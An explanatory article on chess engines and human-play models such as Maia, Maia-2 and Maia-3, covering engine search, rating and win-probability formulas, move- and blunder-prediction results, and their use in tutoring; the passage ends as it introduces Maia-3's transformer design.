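# Chess Engines Trained to Model Human Play, and Their Use in Teaching What Stronger Engines Know

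## Engines, ratings and the parts of a tutor

A chess engine is a computer program built to find the strongest move in a position. Engines have consistently beaten human players since 2005, according to Microsoft Research, and players of every level now use them to check their games. A human-play model is instead trained on games between people to predict the move a person of a given strength will play, including mistakes. People are interested in teaching with these models because the strongest move is often of no use to a learner.

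A club player who is winning might have a choice between two ways to continue. She can swap off the last pawns, leaving her with a king, bishop and knight against a lone king, or she can keep the pawns on the board and have a smaller advantage. An engine will favour the swap, because the side with the bishop and knight can force checkmate within 33 moves from almost any starting position. Stockfish, the best-known engine, can look up such endings in tablebases (databases of solved positions), and it displays the result as an advantage of about 200 pawns.

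She then has to win the ending. Her pieces must drive the enemy king to the edge of the board, where it will head for a corner of the opposite colour to her bishop's squares, because she can force mate only in a corner of the same colour. Moving it along the edge to that corner takes a knight manoeuvre that few people find without having practised it. If fifty moves pass without a capture or a pawn move, her opponent can claim a draw. Anna Ushenina, a women's world champion, failed to mate in time in this ending in the 2013–14 Women's Grand Prix, and the grandmaster Vladimir Epishin allowed stalemate in 2001. A club player who has never studied the ending will probably do no better, so the slower plan with the pawns was the better choice for her.

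Even the best players can struggle to understand an engine's moves. In the sixth game of the 2018 world championship match, Fabiano Caruana had a forced win on move 68, starting with a quiet bishop move to the edge of the board, and a supercomputer following the game found mate in 30. Klein (2018) reported in *World Chess Championship Game 6* that the grandmaster Peter Svidler could not fully explain the win even with the computer's analysis in front of him. Magnus Carlsen, who would have lost to it, said "I just don't understand it". Two moves later, the winning line required Black to put his knight on a square it could not leave, and Firstpost quoted Garry Kasparov as saying that "no human can willingly trap his own knight like that". Caruana played a different move and the game was drawn.

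Commentators call such moves "engine moves". *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) describes how players routinely adopt an engine's recommendation and then find that they cannot follow it up. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues, 2026) points out that the best move is best only if the player goes on to play optimally. That assumption comes from how an engine chooses a move.

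### How an engine picks a move

*What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (Ciancarini and Pareschi, 2026) traces the basic design of chess engines to Claude Shannon, who in 1950 split the choice of a move into search and evaluation. Search looks ahead through possible moves and replies, and evaluation assigns a number to each position the search reaches.

A chess engine chooses its move by a rule called minimax. Suppose White can play move A or move B, and Black has two replies to each. After A, the resulting positions score +3.0 and −1.0 from White's point of view. After B, they score +0.4 and +0.2. Black will choose whichever reply is worse for White, so A is worth −1.0 and B is worth +0.2. White should play B, even though A could lead to the highest score. An engine applies this rule many half-moves deep, assuming at every level that the player to move makes the best available choice. Along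 with its move, it produces a principal variation, which *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026) defines as the sequence of best moves for both sides. In the bishop-and-knight ending, that sequence can run to 33 accurate moves.

With 30 legal moves a turn, eight half-moves make some 650 billion lines. According to the Stockfish project's FAQ, a complete search can realistically reach a depth of only eight, maybe ten, so engines prune the lines they search. Alpha-beta search does this without risk by skipping moves that can't change the result. Once the program has scored move B at +0.2 for White and found one reply to move A that scores −1.0, it skips the other replies to A, because they can't make A better than B. Stockfish adds many riskier shortcuts, which drop or shorten lines that look unpromising and lengthen lines that look important, such as checks. At a depth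 of 50, version 15.1 considered on average about one and a half moves per turn. Because of these shortcuts, Stockfish sometimes overlooks a short checkmate that a plain minimax search would have found sooner.

Stockfish long evaluated positions using rules written by people. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the version that won the 2016 computer championship. It measured features such as material, mobility, pawn structure and king safety, multiplied each by a tuned weight and added up the results. The sum was reliable only in quiet positions, so Stockfish first ran an extra search to play out any pending captures and checks. Stockfish now uses a small neural network that runs in under a microsecond on an ordinary processor.

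Silver and colleagues introduced a rival design, DeepMind's AlphaZero, which started from the rules alone and learned by playing against itself. Its neural network takes in a position and outputs a policy, which gives a probability for each legal move, and a value, which is the expected result on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Monte Carlo tree search uses both to simulate many continuations from the current position. Each simulation favours moves with a high policy probability, a good average value so far and few earlier visits. When it reaches a position it has not seen before, it uses the network's value instead of playing the game out. The program then chooses its move based on how many visits each move has collected. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the policy as controlling how broad the search tree is and the value as controlling how deep it has to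 go.

Training adjusts the network to reduce a loss,

l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

where z is the actual result of a self-play game, v the value the network had predicted, p its policy, π the distribution over moves that the search arrived at, and θ the network's parameters. The squared term punishes wrong forecasts of the result. The middle term pulls the policy towards the conclusions of the search, so the network gradually learns to guess in one step what would otherwise take thousands of simulations. The last term, scaled by a constant c, just keeps the parameters small. The middle term matters most here, because a policy can learn to imitate something other than a search. Human-play models such as Maia come from giving it the moves of people to imitate.

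AlphaZero beat Stockfish in a 100-game match with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses, while examining 80,000 positions a second against Stockfish's 70 million. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) notes that some people later contested the match conditions and that many commentators found AlphaZero's style more human. Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is the free, open-source implementation of AlphaZero's design. Stockfish and Leela both now evaluate positions with neural networks, but Stockfish still pairs a tiny network with an enormous alpha-beta search, while Leela uses a large network and searches a much smaller tree.

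Neither design gives reasons for its moves. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026) observes that an engine's evaluation identifies the preferred move but not the chess ideas behind it.

### Centipawns and winning chances

Engines traditionally give evaluations in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, with +100 meaning an advantage worth one extra pawn. Since version 15.1, released in December 2022, Stockfish has based the scale on game results, so +100 now means that it would win half its games from that position against an equally strong copy of itself. At zero, nearly all such games end in a draw.

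People do not play like two copies of Stockfish, so their winning chances need a conversion of their own. Most of the research on human-play models draws on Lichess, a free chess site with a public record of its games, and Lichess publishes a formula fitted to real games. Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, write it as

WR(cp) = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.00368 × cp))

where cp is the evaluation in centipawns for the player concerned. For an advantage of 100 centipawns the exponential is exp(−0.368), or about 0.69, and 1/1.69 gives 59%. An even position gives 50%. Since many even games are drawn, the figure is easiest to read as an expected score in which a draw counts as half a win.

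The conversion matters because the same centipawn loss changes win probability more in an even position than in a lopsided one. Losing 300 centipawns lowers a player's win probability from 50% to 25% in an even position, but only from about 97.5% to 93% when the player is ahead by 1,000. Researchers therefore tend to define a blunder by win probability. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg count any move that lowers the player's win probability by at least 10 percentage points, using a table of actual results in their data. Jiao and colleagues use the same threshold but calculate the probabilities with the formula, which makes a blunder from an even position a loss of at least about 110 centipawns.

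The formula does not account for who is playing. Its only input is the evaluation, and Lichess calibrates it on games among players rated 2300, far above a typical club member. Stockfish displays an evaluation of 200 pawns for the bishop-and-knight ending, which the formula converts to 100%, whoever has to deliver the mate. Lichess warns that Stockfish can judge how sound a move is but "can't tell us how difficult it is to find".

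### Ratings

The usual measure of a chess player is a rating, a single number that rises and falls with results. In the Elo system, which the International Chess Federation (FIDE) uses, the difference between two ratings gives the expected score of a game between them:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R₁ − R₂)/400))

A player rated 200 points above her opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−0.5)), or about 0.76 per game. This is equivalent to 76 wins in 100 games, with a draw counting as half a win. At a gap of 400 points, the expected score is 0.91. After a game, each player's rating changes in proportion to the difference between the actual and expected scores. If the maximum change is 20 points, the 200-point underdog gains 15 for a win, while the favourite gains 5.

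This curve has the same shape as the conversion from centipawns, so the two can be compared. A player rated 200 points above the opponent has an expected score of 76%, which corresponds to an evaluation of about 313 centipawns, or very roughly a three-pawn lead. A difference in rating can therefore easily outweigh the engine's evaluation of the position. The same 200 points are presumably worth more pawns among weaker players, who turn an advantage into a win less reliably.

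Lichess' *Chess rating systems* explains that a rating compares players only within the pool that produced it, and acknowledges that Lichess ratings can often be higher than FIDE's. Lichess uses Glicko-2, a descendant of Elo that also tracks how volatile a player's results are, and rates each speed of play separately. New players start at 1500, and the median stays close to that. In the 2020 data of McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, the mean was 1525, with 5% of players below 1000 and 10% above 2000. Hamade and colleagues place a Lichess rating of 1100 at roughly the 20th percentile. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) gives 1200 as an intermediate player's rating in the US federation and 2100 as a local champion's, and adds that online ratings run significantly higher. So "a 1500 player" in a study of Lichess games is an average user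 of the site, and probably somewhat weaker than a 1500 player at a tournament.

Some lists rate Stockfish above 4000, based on games against other engines. The Stockfish project considers a rating on the human scale almost impossible to establish, because a person would first have to draw and win a handful of games against the program.

### What a tutor needs to know

Designers of tutoring software commonly divide it into three parts. The domain model can solve problems in the subject and tell right answers from wrong ones. The student model represents a particular learner, or a typical learner at some level, including what she knows and what she is likely to do next. The teaching policy uses both models to decide what to present, when to step in and how to explain. ("Policy" here does not mean a neural network's move probabilities.) Jiao and colleagues point out that a simulated student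 should match what the real student knows, whereas a tutor can keep its expert knowledge and adapt its explanations to the learner.

In the bishop-and-knight ending, the domain model shows that the position is won. With a student model, the tutor could also predict that a player rated 1400, for example, will probably fail to checkmate within the fifty-move limit. The teaching policy then determines whether to teach the ending, and good teachers disagree about that. The ending occurs about once in 6,000 games. Jeremy Silman left it out of his endgame course because he had met it only once and thought learning it would take hours of study. Andy Soltis, a grandmaster who has never had it in a game, argues for learning it because the technique carries over to other positions. An engine evaluation cannot settle the disagreement, since both men already know the ending is won.

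Chess software has mostly relied on the domain model alone. A player who runs an engine over her game gets a list of every move that fell short. Ashton Anderson, one of the creators of Maia at the University of Toronto, complains that such programs "can't separate out what you should work on". Human coaches do this routinely, drawing on long experience of the mistakes players make at each level.

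McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg date definitive superhuman play to 2005, so chess has had an excellent domain model for about two decades. Usable student models are much newer, and they raise the question of how much better a machine that can already find the best move teaches when it can also predict the student's moves.

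## How Maia learned to predict human moves

Before Maia, a player who wanted a human-like computer opponent usually had to settle for a weakened engine. Lichess's "Play with the computer" feature offers eight versions of Stockfish, each with a limited search depth, and other sites have similar features. At the right setting, such an engine wins about as many games against club players as another club player would. Its moves may still be quite different from a club player's, since two players with identical results can choose different moves in most positions.

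McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, working with Siddhartha Sen and Ashton Anderson, asked whether weakening a superhuman program by reducing a natural parameter, such as its search depth, makes its decisions more or less like human ones. They called this the attenuation problem. Chess players had long felt that weak engines were easy to beat without seeming human, but the researchers knew of no measurements that tested this.

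### Weakened engines as models of people

Maia's developers took positions from real games and measured how often each program chose the move the person had played, known as move-matching accuracy. They measured this separately for players of different ratings. A program that plays like people rated 1100 should match their moves more often than those of weaker or stronger players.

They tested 15 versions of Stockfish, with search depths from 1 to 15, and none behaved this way. The engines matched between 33% and 41% of human moves, and every version predicted stronger players better. Depth 15 matched roughly 36% of moves by players rated 1100 and 41% by players rated 1900. The strongest versions were the best at predicting players of almost every rating, so weakening Stockfish did not help it predict weak players' moves. This is probably because many of the best moves are obvious, such as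 recapturing a piece, so even weak players often find them, and a stronger engine finds more of them.

Stockfish's accuracy at predicting human moves did not rise steadily with search depth. Depth 1 peaked at 39.1% and depth 5 at only 35.4%, while depths 11, 13 and 15 were almost equally accurate, although they differ considerably in playing strength. Stockfish seems to get stronger in a way that has little to do with how people improve. Maia Chess' *Introducing Maia* (2020), the researchers' plain-language account, likens the weakened versions to regular Stockfish "with a lot of noise mixed in".

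Leela can be weakened in a different way, by stopping its self-play training early. The researchers tested eight snapshots from one training run, which the Leela project labels with internal ratings that are not comparable to Lichess ratings. The strongest snapshot, labelled 3200, matched 46% of moves by players rated 1900, which was better than any version of Stockfish tested. The weak snapshots predicted players at every level poorly, and the one labelled 1000 never matched more than 26.3% of moves. The snapshot labelled 2700 matched about 40% of moves whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900. The mistakes of a partly trained Leela are mostly different from those of human beginners.

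### Training on people's games

Maia keeps the network design of AlphaZero and Leela but trains on human games instead of self-play games. The researchers took rated Lichess games from 2017 to 2019 and sorted them into nine rating bins, from 1100–1199 to 1900–1999, keeping only games in which both players fell in the same bin. They left out the fastest games, in which each player has a minute or less, and dropped the rest of a game once either player had under 30 seconds left. For each bin, they drew 4 million games from each year and trained a separate network on the resulting 12 million. The nine networks, now known together as Maia-1, differ only in the ratings of the players whose games they learned from.

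The main part of the training loss is AlphaZero's, with the person's move in place of the search's conclusions. For a single position it is

l = (z − v)² − log p(m)

where z and v are again the actual and forecast results, m is the move the person played and p(m) is the probability the network had given it. If the network gave the move a probability of 50%, the second term is 0.69, and if it gave the move 10%, the term is 2.30.

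Suppose that in some position 50% of players rated 1400 push a pawn, 30% retreat a knight and 20% castle. The average loss is lowest when the network outputs exactly those percentages, whether or not the pawn push is a good move. So a network trained this way learns how often people choose each move, and it predicts the most likely one.

However, the network can rarely learn those percentages by counting. Microsoft Research's *The human side of AI for chess* explains that most positions in real games occur only once, because there are hundreds of billions of possible positions after just four moves by each player. The network therefore has to generalise from similar positions. Each network trained on about 410 million positions, in 400,000 batches of 1,024. The networks are small, with six blocks of two convolutional layers each. A much larger version, with 24 wider blocks, was only slightly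 more accurate, so network size was not what limited accuracy.

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg also gave Maia the previous 12 ply, meaning the last six moves by each player. In principle a chess engine has little use for this, because the best move depends almost entirely on the current position. A person's next move often continues a plan, though, and the recent moves give a hint of what the plan is. Including them raised accuracy by about 3 percentage points. (A later paper from the same laboratory, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, lists the original Maia as using no history, which contradicts the 2020 description.)

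### Why Maia does not search

The released networks run inside Leela's software, and Maia Chess tells users to turn off search by limiting it to one node. The network then evaluates the position once and picks a move. When the researchers added a search of ten simulated continuations, Maia's accuracy at predicting human moves fell by 5 to 10 percentage points, and further simulations made no difference.

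One of the positions in *Introducing Maia* helps to explain the drop. White has a large advantage and can push a pawn to b6, attacking the black queen. The push is tempting but wrong, because the queen captures on c5 and most of White's advantage disappears. The Maia networks for ratings 1100 to 1400 predict the push, which the player in the game made. Even a short search would probably find the queen's capture and lead the program to choose a better move, so it would fail to predict the player's. The moves in the training data already reflect how far people at a given level tend to look ahead, so a search adds calculation that the players did not do.

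Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, found that this depends on how freely the search can overrule the network. At each step, Monte Carlo tree search picks the move a with the highest value of

Q(a) + c · p(a) · √N / (1 + n(a))

where Q(a) is the average value of the move so far, p(a) its probability in the human policy, n(a) the number of times the search has tried it and N the total for all moves. When the constant c is large, the search stays close to what people play. When c is small, it goes after whatever scores best. Jacob and colleagues ran three Maia networks with 50 simulations per move, on players of the matching rating, and measured the percentage of moves predicted:

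| Network | No search | c = 5 | c = 2 | c = 1 | c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia 1100 | 51.1 | 51.3 | 50.8 | 49.5 | 47.4 |
| Maia 1500 | 52.4 | 52.9 | 52.8 | 51.9 | 50.1 |
| Maia 1900 | 53.2 | 54.0 | 54.3 | 53.8 | 52.4 |

A search that can stray far from the human policy lowers prediction accuracy by 3.7 points at 1100 but by less than a point at 1900. A search held close to the human policy raises it slightly, by 0.2 points at 1100 and 1.1 at 1900. Stronger players calculate more, so it makes sense that some calculation helps to predict their moves. These losses are all smaller than the one in the original study, which suggests that the search settings there were especially unsuitable for prediction.

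Later work supports the more qualified version of the claim. In *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024), adding search raised the move-prediction accuracy of Allie, a human-play model, from 55.7% to 55.9%. In *Matilda*, Carlson (2026) gave a model Stockfish's scores for the 16 moves that Maia-3, the latest Maia, ranked as most likely. The model's average prediction loss, the −log p(m) used in Maia's training, was 4.3% lower than Maia-3's for players rated 2800–2900 on Lichess and 21.9% lower for those above 3000. The reduction was under 1% for players rated 2500–2800, but most of their positions had no Stockfish scores, so this result doesn't show whether search would have helped. For the club players that Maia was built to imitate, leaving search out barely reduces accuracy.

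### How well it predicts

For the main test, the researchers used games from December 2019, a month they had kept out of the training data. They drew 10,000 games from each rating bin and removed the first 10 ply of each game, which players often know by heart. They also removed moves made with under 30 seconds on the clock, when players may move almost at random. That left about 500,000 positions per bin. They tested every Maia, Leela and Stockfish version on the same positions.

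| Program | Best accuracy | Rating bin where it did best |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, depth 1 | 39.1% | 1900 |
| Stockfish, depth 15 | 41.1% | 1900 |
| Leela 1000 | 26.3% | 1100 |
| Leela 3200 | 46.0% | 1900 |
| Maia 1100 | 50.8% | 1200 |
| Maia 1300 | 51.8% | 1400 |
| Maia 1500 | 52.2% | 1700 |
| Maia 1700 | 52.7% | 1800 |
| Maia 1900 | 52.9% | 1900 |

The lowest accuracy for any Maia network was 46%, when Maia 1900 predicted the moves of players rated 1100, and this equals the best result of any other engine at any rating. Each network's accuracy also peaks once, near the rating it was trained on and usually one bin above it, and falls on both sides. The researchers had looked for this pattern in the weakened engines and not found it.

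Maia's developers had not been sure that human players at each level would have a distinct style. Weak players might have played the same moves as strong players, with more random blunders. A network trained on players rated 1100 would then have had nothing special to learn about them, since nobody can predict a random blunder. But the networks' prediction accuracy peaks at different ratings, which shows that players do have what Maia Chess calls an "1100-rated style". In the b6 position, the networks for 1500 and above switch to the correct move, capturing on a6 to open the queenside. The error belongs to a stage of learning that a typical player eventually outgrows.

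Most of what Maia learned is how people in general play chess, and the part specific to a rating is a fairly small correction. Maia 1100 and Maia 1900 choose the same move in 65% of positions, and neighbouring networks in the study's comparison agree in nearly 80%. Using Maia 1900 instead of Maia 1100 to predict the moves of players rated 1100 lowers accuracy by only about 5 percentage points. A tutor would need the rating-specific part most, because it covers the moves that separate a learner from slightly stronger players.

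### Why no model can match every move

An accuracy of 53% is better than it sounds, because even a perfect model of human play could not predict every move. In the example where players rated 1400 split 50–30–20 between three moves, a model that knew those percentages exactly could still name only one move, and it would be right half the time. In any position, the highest average score for a single prediction is the share of players who choose the most popular move. The ceiling for a whole test is the average of those shares. It is well below 100% because people with the same rating have different styles, and the same person may play differently on seeing a position again. Nobody knows exactly where the ceiling is, because when a position occurs only once, there is no way to count how players would divide.

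The maximum accuracy also depends on the information the model receives. In *Otter*, Kumar S (2026) trained versions of one model with different inputs and tested them on 1.1 million Lichess positions. With only the position and the players' ratings, the model predicted 47.6% of moves. Adding the last 20 ply raised this to 52.9%, and adding the clock and time control raised it to 55.2%. Some of the apparent randomness in human play therefore comes from information missing from the model's inputs. On one common test set, Monroe and colleagues report 57.1% for Maia-3 and 51.6% for the original Maia, and they also found that recent board positions helped substantially. Maia Chess reports up to 65% for networks further trained on a single player's games.

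Some moves are much easier to predict than others. The Allie study found that the original Maia correctly predicted 85% of pawn promotions and 73% of castling moves, and that human moves become more predictable as a game goes on. The move a person plays is among Otter's top five predictions 91% of the time, and it is usually still among the leading candidates when Otter's first choice is wrong. For a tutor, a good list of moves a student might play may be more useful than the single best guess.

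Maia has more trouble predicting mistakes. Its accuracy rises above 60% on the best human moves and falls to around 25% on the worst blunders. It still predicts human moves better than Leela at almost every level of move quality, and predicting the exact blunder one time in four is impressive, given how many ways there are to go wrong. But a model that predicts the most common move will predict too few blunders, as Kumar S also found with Otter. If 40% of players find the right move in a position and the other 60% split evenly among six mistakes, the model will predict the right move because it is the most common, even though most players will go wrong.

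### Predicting blunders directly

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg therefore also tried to predict whether the player's next move would be a blunder of any kind. A move predictor could in principle do this by adding up its probabilities for all the bad moves. The researchers tried this with the Maia networks, but networks trained specially for the task did far better.

Two of the four had worked on a simpler version before. Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, used positions with at most six pieces, which tablebases have solved completely. They counted a move as a blunder if it turned a won position into a draw or loss, or a drawn one into a loss. Their simplest measure of difficulty was β, the share of legal moves that are blunders. If a player is c times as likely to choose any given sound move as any given blunder, the chance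 of a blunder is

β / (c − (c − 1)β)

The formula fit best with c at about 15 for amateurs playing online and about 100 for top tournament players. When half the legal moves are blunders, it gives the amateurs a 6% chance of blundering and the top players 1%. When nine in ten are blunders, those chances rise to 38% and 8%.

Anderson and colleagues found that the position predicted amateurs' blunders far better than the players' ratings did. On a set of moves, half of them blunders, features of the position alone predicted blunders with 75% accuracy. The two players' ratings alone gave 55% and the time remaining 53%, against 50% for guessing, and adding either to the position features did not improve accuracy. Ratings were more useful when the exact position was held fixed, predicting blunders with 62% accuracy on average. In a few of the most common positions, stronger players even blundered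 more often than weaker ones. All the positions were simple endings from three-minute games, so the relative importance of position and skill could well be different in a complicated middlegame.

The 2020 study extended the task to whole games, where tablebases can't be used to determine which moves are errors. The researchers instead used the roughly 10% of Lichess games that already had Stockfish evaluations and applied their 10-point threshold for a blunder. The training set held 182 million blunders and 272 million other moves from April 2017 to September 2019, and the test set held 9 million of each from October 2019. Some models received only the board position as input, while others also received the players' ratings, the share of time each had left and Stockfish's evaluation.

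| Model | Board only | Board and game information |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 56.4% | 63.0% |
| Fully connected network | 62.9% | 66.0% |
| Residual convolutional network | 67.7% | 71.7% |

The random forest, which averages the votes of many decision trees, was the best of several standard baselines the researchers tried. They trained these baselines on only 3 million moves, so part of the gap may come from the amount of data. The residual network has the same kind of design as Maia. Some of the benefit of the extra information probably comes from the evaluation, because a 10-point drop is less likely in a lopsided position.

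A network with 71.7% accuracy on a balanced test would be a poor blunder alarm in a real game, where most moves are not blunders. If 5% of moves were blunders and the network were right 71.7% of the time on blunders and other moves alike, only about 12% of its warnings would come before an actual blunder. A tutor could still use its scores to pick out the positions where a blunder is most likely.

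Predictions about groups of players were more accurate. The researchers collected positions that had occurred more than ten times and trained networks to predict whether over 10% of the players who faced each one had blundered. After training on 1.06 million such positions, a fully connected network was right 69.5% of the time on a balanced test set of 119,000 others, and the best residual network was right 76.9% of the time. The researchers suggest that grouping players averages out some of the noise in individual decisions. The labels are rough for the rarer positions, since two blunders in eleven games are enough to pass the threshold. Exact positions also tend to recur only near the start or end of a game, so the data contain almost no middlegames.

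## Maia-2 and Maia-3, single models for the whole range of skill

A player rated 1400 who wants to know what to learn next could ask which of her mistakes players rated 1500 or 1600 no longer make. To answer her with Maia-1, a tutor would have to compare the predictions of separate networks. Each of the nine networks predicts best near its own rating, as McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg intended, but their predictions for a single position can change erratically from one rating to the next.

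*Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a puzzle in which one move delivers checkmate. Maia 1100 finds the mate and Maia 1700 misses it, so a player who improved as these networks predict would stop seeing the mate while gaining 600 rating points. Because the networks were trained separately, some of the differences between networks for neighbouring ratings are presumably accidents of training. A tutor cannot tell these from real differences between players.

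Tang and colleagues therefore built Maia-2, a single network that takes the players' ratings as input, a technique called skill conditioning. On the same puzzle, its predicted probability of the mate rises steadily from 22% at a rating of 1100 to 45% at 1900, and the mate becomes its most likely move at 1500.

### Monotonic and transitional positions

Tang and colleagues used two measures of how coherent a model's predictions are across ratings. A position is monotonic if the probability the model gives the best move rises with every step up in rating. It is transitional if the model predicts a wrong move up to some rating and the best move at every rating above it.

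Suppose a model gives the best move a probability of 20%, 26%, 31%, 38% and 45% at five successive ratings. The position is monotonic. It would not be monotonic if the third figure were 25%, although so small a dip would not matter to a tutor. Whether a position is transitional depends only on the model's first choice at each rating. A tutor can use the rating where that choice changes to estimate when players start to find the move.

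The researchers applied both measures to about 100,000 positions that already had Stockfish evaluations. About 1% of the positions were monotonic for Maia-1 and 27% for Maia-2. About 17% were transitional for Maia-1 and 22% for Maia-2.

| Players' rating | Monotonic, Maia-1 | Monotonic, Maia-2 | Transitional, Maia-1 | Transitional, Maia-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1600 | 1.6% | 27.6% | 13.3% | 22.6% |
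| 1600–1999 | 1.4% | 28.5% | 18.1% | 23.4% |
| 2000 and above | 1.1% | 26.4% | 20.5% | 21.7% |

The share of transitional positions could never approach 100%, because even weak players find the best move in many positions and even strong players miss it in others. Maia-2's largest improvement over Maia-1 is in positions from players rated below 1600, who probably need a tutor most.

Maia-2 is still not monotonic in nearly three quarters of positions. Its designers encouraged coherence but chose not to enforce it, because a strict rule could hide real differences between levels. Anderson and colleagues had found a few endgame positions in which stronger players blunder more often than weaker ones, and a model forced to be monotonic would get those wrong.

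A smooth rise in the predictions also doesn't show that any one person improves smoothly, because Maia-2 learned from the games of different people at each rating rather than from the same people's games as they improved.

### How Maia-2 combines ratings with the board

Maia-2 sorts ratings into 11 categories, from below 1100 to 2000 and above. For each category it learns an embedding, a list of 128 numbers. It looks up one embedding (e_a) for the player to move and another (e_o) for the opponent. Tang and colleagues preferred categories to the raw rating because they did not expect play to change in proportion to rating. One drawback is that all players below 1100 share one embedding, and all players rated 2000 or above share another.

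A separate part of the network, the board encoder, processes the position without any information about the players. Its input is 18 grids of 8 × 8 squares. Twelve show where each type of piece stands, and the rest show whose turn it is, which castling moves are still possible and whether an en passant capture is available. Twelve blocks of convolutional layers, similar to Maia-1's, turn the 18 grids into eight grids called feature maps, and training determines what each map represents.

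The network then combines the ratings and the feature maps using attention, an operation that mixes pieces of information in proportions that depend on the input. For each feature map, it computes three lists of numbers called a query, a key and a value. It compares every query with every key to get a score, turns the scores into weights, and uses the weights to average the values. Maia-2 adds the ratings to the queries:

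Q* = Q + (e_a ⊕ e_o)W*

Q is a table with one query per feature map. The symbol ⊕ means joining the two embeddings end to end, which gives a list of 256 numbers. W* is a learned matrix that converts this list into 64 numbers, the length of one query. The network adds these 64 numbers to every row of Q to get the adjusted queries, Q*. The attention step is then

h = softmax(Q*Kᵀ / √d)V

where K holds the keys, V the values and d is the length of a query. Softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Maia-2 has two blocks of attention, each with 16 copies of this operation (called heads) running side by side.

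If r is the 64 numbers that come from the ratings, the score for a query q and a key k changes from q·k to q·k + r·k, so the ratings raise the weight of some feature maps and lower the weight of others. For example, if two maps each have a weight of 50% and a higher rating adds 2 to the first map's scaled score, the weights become 88% and 12%. In the first block the keys come only from the board, so the same rating can shift the weights differently in different positions.

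Tang and colleagues tested a simpler version that appended the rating embeddings to the encoded board and had no attention step. Trained on the same data as Maia-1, it predicted 51.8% of moves, compared with 52.7% for the full design.

Maia-2 learns to predict the move and the result of the game, as well as extra information such as which moves are legal, which piece the player will move and whether the move will give check. Leaving out these extra targets lowered accuracy to 52.1%.

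The training data also differ from Maia-1's. The researchers used only Rapid games, because a player rated 1800 in Rapid is significantly weaker than one rated 1800 in the faster Blitz. They also included games between players of different strengths, which Maia-1's training had left out. Such games are rare, so the researchers split Lichess's archive into chunks of 20,000 games and took at most 20 games per chunk for each pair of rating categories. This reduced 5.1 billion games to 169 million, which contain 9.1 billion positions.

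### How much more accurate Maia-2 is

The main test used positions from December 2019, the month Maia-1's developers had also kept for testing. The table shows the percentage of moves each model predicted correctly. The averages weight the three rating groups equally.

| Players' rating | Maia 1100 | Maia 1500 | Maia 1900 | Maia-2, same source data as Maia-1 | Maia-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1600 | 51.5 | 50.8 | 48.5 | 51.5 | 51.7 |
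| 1600–1999 | 49.1 | 52.6 | 52.3 | 53.5 | 54.2 |
| 2000 and above | 45.9 | 50.8 | 53.2 | 53.2 | 53.9 |
| Average | 48.8 | 51.4 | 51.3 | 52.7 | 53.3 |

Maia-2's average is 1.9 percentage points above that of Maia 1500, the best single Maia-1 network. A version of Maia-2 trained on Maia-1's source data is 1.35 points above it, so Tang and colleagues attribute 73% of the gain to the architecture and 27% to the additional data. The architecture's share also includes any gain from games between unequal players in that source, which Maia-1's training had discarded but a single model can learn from.

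The comparison with one fixed network somewhat overstates Maia-2's lead, since anyone using Maia-1 would choose the network closest to the player's rating. With the best of the three Maia-1 networks for each group, the average lead falls to 0.8 points, and below a rating of 1600 it is only about 0.2. Outside tests that match the network to the player disagree about the size of the gain. Siu and Istead (2026), in *UniMaia*, found an accuracy of 50.4% for Maia-1 and 52.3% for Maia-2 on a set of Blitz games, while Monroe and colleagues report 51.6% and 52.0% for games from the same source. So Maia-2's main advantage for teaching is probably its coherence, with a smaller improvement in accuracy.

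Accuracy depends only on a model's first choice, so the researchers also measured perplexity, which uses the probability the model gave to the move the person played. Perplexity is the exponential of the average −log p(m), the loss used in training. A model that always split its probability evenly among four moves, including the one played, would have a perplexity of 4. Maia-2 averaged 4.07 and the best Maia-1 network 4.67, equivalent to typical probabilities of about 25% and 21% for the move played. The gap was again smaller below 1600, at 4.30 against 4.44.

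Researchers can also use Maia-2 to measure how much each player's rating matters, by changing one rating and holding everything else fixed. Changing the rating of the player to move altered the predicted move in up to 22% of positions, and changing the opponent's rating altered it in up to 6%. People sometimes play differently against a stronger opponent, but their own skill matters far more.

Maia 1100 and Maia 1900 had disagreed in 35% of positions. The two studies used different positions, but the lower figure for Maia-2 suggests either that much of the disagreement between the older networks was noise, or that Maia-2 responds too little to ratings. *ChessMimic* (Johnson, 2026) provides some evidence for the second explanation. Johnson ran Maia-2's Blitz version on 74,424 Lichess puzzles, each with one correct move. It solved 63.7% with the rating set below 1000 and 66.1% with the rating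 set between 1600 and 1700, and no higher setting did better.

Johnson attributes the plateau to Maia-2 treating all ratings outside its trained range alike. That can't be the whole explanation, because the plateau starts at around 1600, well inside the range. Players rated 1900 almost certainly solve many more puzzles than players rated 1000. Maia-2's predictions may change smoothly with rating but still understate how much tactical skill improves, so a tutor relying on them could expect too much of a beginner.

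### How Maia-3 represents the board

Monroe and colleagues replaced the convolutional encoder with a transformer, a network built mainly from layers of attention, and called the design Chessformer. Maia-3, the version trained on human games, comes in sizes of 5, 23 and 79 million parameters.

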